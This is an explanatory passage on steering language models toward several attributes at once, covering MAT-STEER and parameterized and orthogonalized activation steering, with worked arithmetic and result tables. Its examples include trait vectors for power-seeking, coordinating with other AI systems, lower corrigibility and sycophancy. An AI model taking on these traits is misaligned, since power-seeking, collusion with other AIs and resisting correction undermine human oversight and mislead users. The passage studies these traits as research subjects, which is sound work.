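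Value vectors can interact even when they are at right angles. Suppose a score is the product of two parameters that both start at 1. Raising either one to 2 raises the score to 2. If the effects were additive, raising both would give 3, but the product is 4. Neural networks contain many such products, because later layers multiply the results of earlier ones.

Xu and colleagues offer a proof that more independent vectors give better combined models. The proof splits a value vector into a useful part and an interfering part, then assumes that the interfering part does more damage when the vectors are more dependent, which is most of what has to be proved. It also omits the second value vector's direct effect on the first value's score, which is the side effect in question.

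Xu and colleagues chose the mixtures they report by building many candidates, scoring them on validation prompts and keeping those on the Pareto front. This is a reasonable way to find a good model, and they tested the chosen mixtures on separate prompts. But the result shows only that some good mixtures exist, not that a user who sets helpfulness to 0.8 and harmlessness to 0.3 will get the expected answer.

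Setting the two strengths independently also gives more mixtures to choose from. In steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, independent strengths allow 121 mixtures, while strengths that must sum to 1 allow 11. The best of 121 mixtures will tend to look better than the best of 11 even if the vectors are no better. A stronger test would predict each mixture's scores from the single-value models before building it.

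### Adding vectors to activations

Developers can also leave the parameters unchanged and alter the model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates for each token at each layer. The usual method starts with examples that show a trait and examples that don't. Let *a* and *b* be the average activations for the two sets at one layer. The steering vector is *v* = *a* − *b*, and while the model writes, the developer replaces each activation *x* at that layer with

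$$x+s\,v$$

where *s* is the strength. For several traits, the developer adds several vectors.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues developed a more selective version, MAT-STEER, in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025). It learns a vector for each attribute and a gate that sets the vector's strength at each token. Training encourages intervention on few tokens and makes the vectors approximately orthogonal (at right angles to each other). This orthogonality is a property of directions inside the model, unlike Chang and colleagues' orthogonality score, which measures side effects in the finished text.

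*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used simpler vectors, mostly on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. The paper studied traits such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. The model chose between two answers, one of which showed the trait, and its score was the difference between the two answers' logits (the raw numbers that are converted into probabilities). Results were roughly similar when a language model judged longer texts.

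They made two main changes to ordinary steering. *Parameterized steering* moves each activation to a chosen position along the trait's direction, instead of pushing every activation by the same amount. If *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *t* the chosen position, the new activation is

$$x+(t-u\cdot x)\,u$$

An activation that is already at *t* stays where it is. The other change, orthogonalization, is meant to let users control several traits separately.

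### Why the order of steering matters

The directions for power-seeking and coordination have a cosine of 0.87. Suppose an activation starts at 0 on both, and the user wants +1 on power-seeking and −1 on coordination. Setting power-seeking to +1 also moves coordination to 0.87. Setting coordination to −1 then requires a move of −1.87 along its direction, which shifts power-seeking by −1.87 × 0.87 = −1.63. Power-seeking ends at −0.63 instead of the intended +1. If the order is reversed, power-seeking reaches its target but coordination does not.

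With both targets at +1, the same calculation leaves the first trait at 1.11, close to its target. Order therefore matters most for requests that go against the correlation.

Ogasawara and colleagues remove the order effect by changing the coordinates. They write each activation as

$$x=r+c_1u_1+c_2u_2$$

where *r* is the part at right angles to both directions, and then set the amounts *c*₁ and *c*₂. Changing *c*₁ leaves *c*₂ alone, so the order can't matter. By the same formula, though, raising *c*₁ still moves the activation along the original direction *u*₁, which points mostly the same way as *u*₂. The new coordinates are independent, but the directions of movement are as close as before.

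This may explain why considerable side effects remain. The next table shows sensitivity, which is how much the measured trait's score varies as the strength of the other trait changes (lower is better).

| Measured trait, other trait | Cosine | Ordinary steering | Parameterized, measured trait first | Parameterized, measured trait second | Orthogonalized and parameterized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
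| Power, coordination | 0.87 | 2.17 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| Coordination, power | 0.87 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Wealth, corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Myopia, wealth | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of ten pairings with cosines of at least 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

The full method cuts average sensitivity by almost half compared with ordinary steering. Much of that improvement comes from parameterized steering, which also helps when the cosine is only 0.03 and there is almost nothing to orthogonalize. Without orthogonalization, average sensitivity is 0.98 for a trait set first and 0.36 for one set second. The mean of 0.67 is lower than the 0.83 with orthogonalization, so orthogonalization divides the sensitivity evenly between the traits but doesn't reduce the total.

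The controls still worked despite the lower sensitivity. Among the strongly correlated traits, moving a trait's setting from −1 to +1 changed its score by an average of 3.2 to 3.5 points with the full method, depending on the other trait's setting, and by only 1.6 to 1.8 points with ordinary steering.

### Warmth without sycophancy

One of Ogasawara and colleagues' examples is a therapy assistant that should be warm but not sycophantic, meaning it shouldn't agree with patients merely to please them. The table shows how often the model chose the sycophantic or warm answer.

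| Steering | Sycophantic (%) | Warm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary steering | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalized and parameterized | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Ordinary steering fails mostly because reducing sycophancy also lowers warmth by 35 points, while the warmth vector raises it by only 4.5. Adding these two effects predicts 31.0% warm answers, close to the measured 30.0%. The new method recovers 13 points of warmth, but the model is still less warm than before steering.

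The examples used to learn the vectors may limit what any choice of coordinates can do. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their examples by warmth and sycophancy, almost none were warm without being sycophantic. They had designed each example to show only one trait, but some seem to have shown both. The model can be steered toward warmth without sycophancy, but the data provide little evidence of what a good answer with that combination looks like.

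### What orthogonal vectors can lose

Another common approach is to make the directions orthogonal by removing the part they share. As a hypothetical example, suppose the helpfulness direction is (1, 0) and the correctness direction is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. If each value's score rises by the distance moved along its own direction, a push of 1 towards correctness raises correctness by 1 and helpfulness by 0.8.

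Subtracting the shared part from the correctness direction leaves (0, 0.6), or (0, 1) after scaling back to length 1. A push of 1 along this new direction raises correctness without changing helpfulness, but only by 0.6, which is 40% less than before.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the shared part contains. If annotators simply gave high correctness scores to answers they liked, removing it corrects an error in the data. But correct answers often are more helpful, as discussed in the section on training data. The shared part might then contain the model's tendency to check its facts, and removing it would make the correctness setting less effective at producing correct answers. The angle is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The adversarial reward models described earlier have a similar weakness.

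A comparison with MAT-STEER may show this drawback, although Ogasawara and colleagues' method changes coordinates rather than deleting a shared part. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards less bias, less toxicity and more truthfulness at the same time. The table gives the percentage of good answers on BBQ, Toxigen and TruthfulQA, which test these three attributes.

| Method | Bias | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
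|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary steering, original range | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Ordinary steering, adjusted range | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Parameterized | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Orthogonalized and parameterized | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

The adjusted range excludes strengths at which more steering stops increasing the trait. Even so, adding three vectors in the ordinary way made all three attributes worse. Orthogonalization lowered every score by up to 5.5 points compared with parameterized steering alone. All three requests here are for desirable changes, so any part the vectors share probably helps all three, and there is little reason to separate it out.

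The MAT-STEER paper reports gains of 8.5, 9.5 and 12.0 points on the three tests, and the orthogonalized method gained 10.0, 6.0 and 15.5. These gains don't establish which method is better, because Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't reproduce MAT-STEER's data split and their unsteered model scored 89.0% on toxicity, compared with 48.1% for MAT-STEER's.

A developer could investigate the overlap between two vectors by relearning both from data with equal numbers of examples for every combination of the two traits. This should shrink any overlap that came from a correlation in the original data, but mostly preserve overlap that reflects a real connection between the traits. For warmth and sycophancy, someone would first have to write enough warm answers that disagree with the user.
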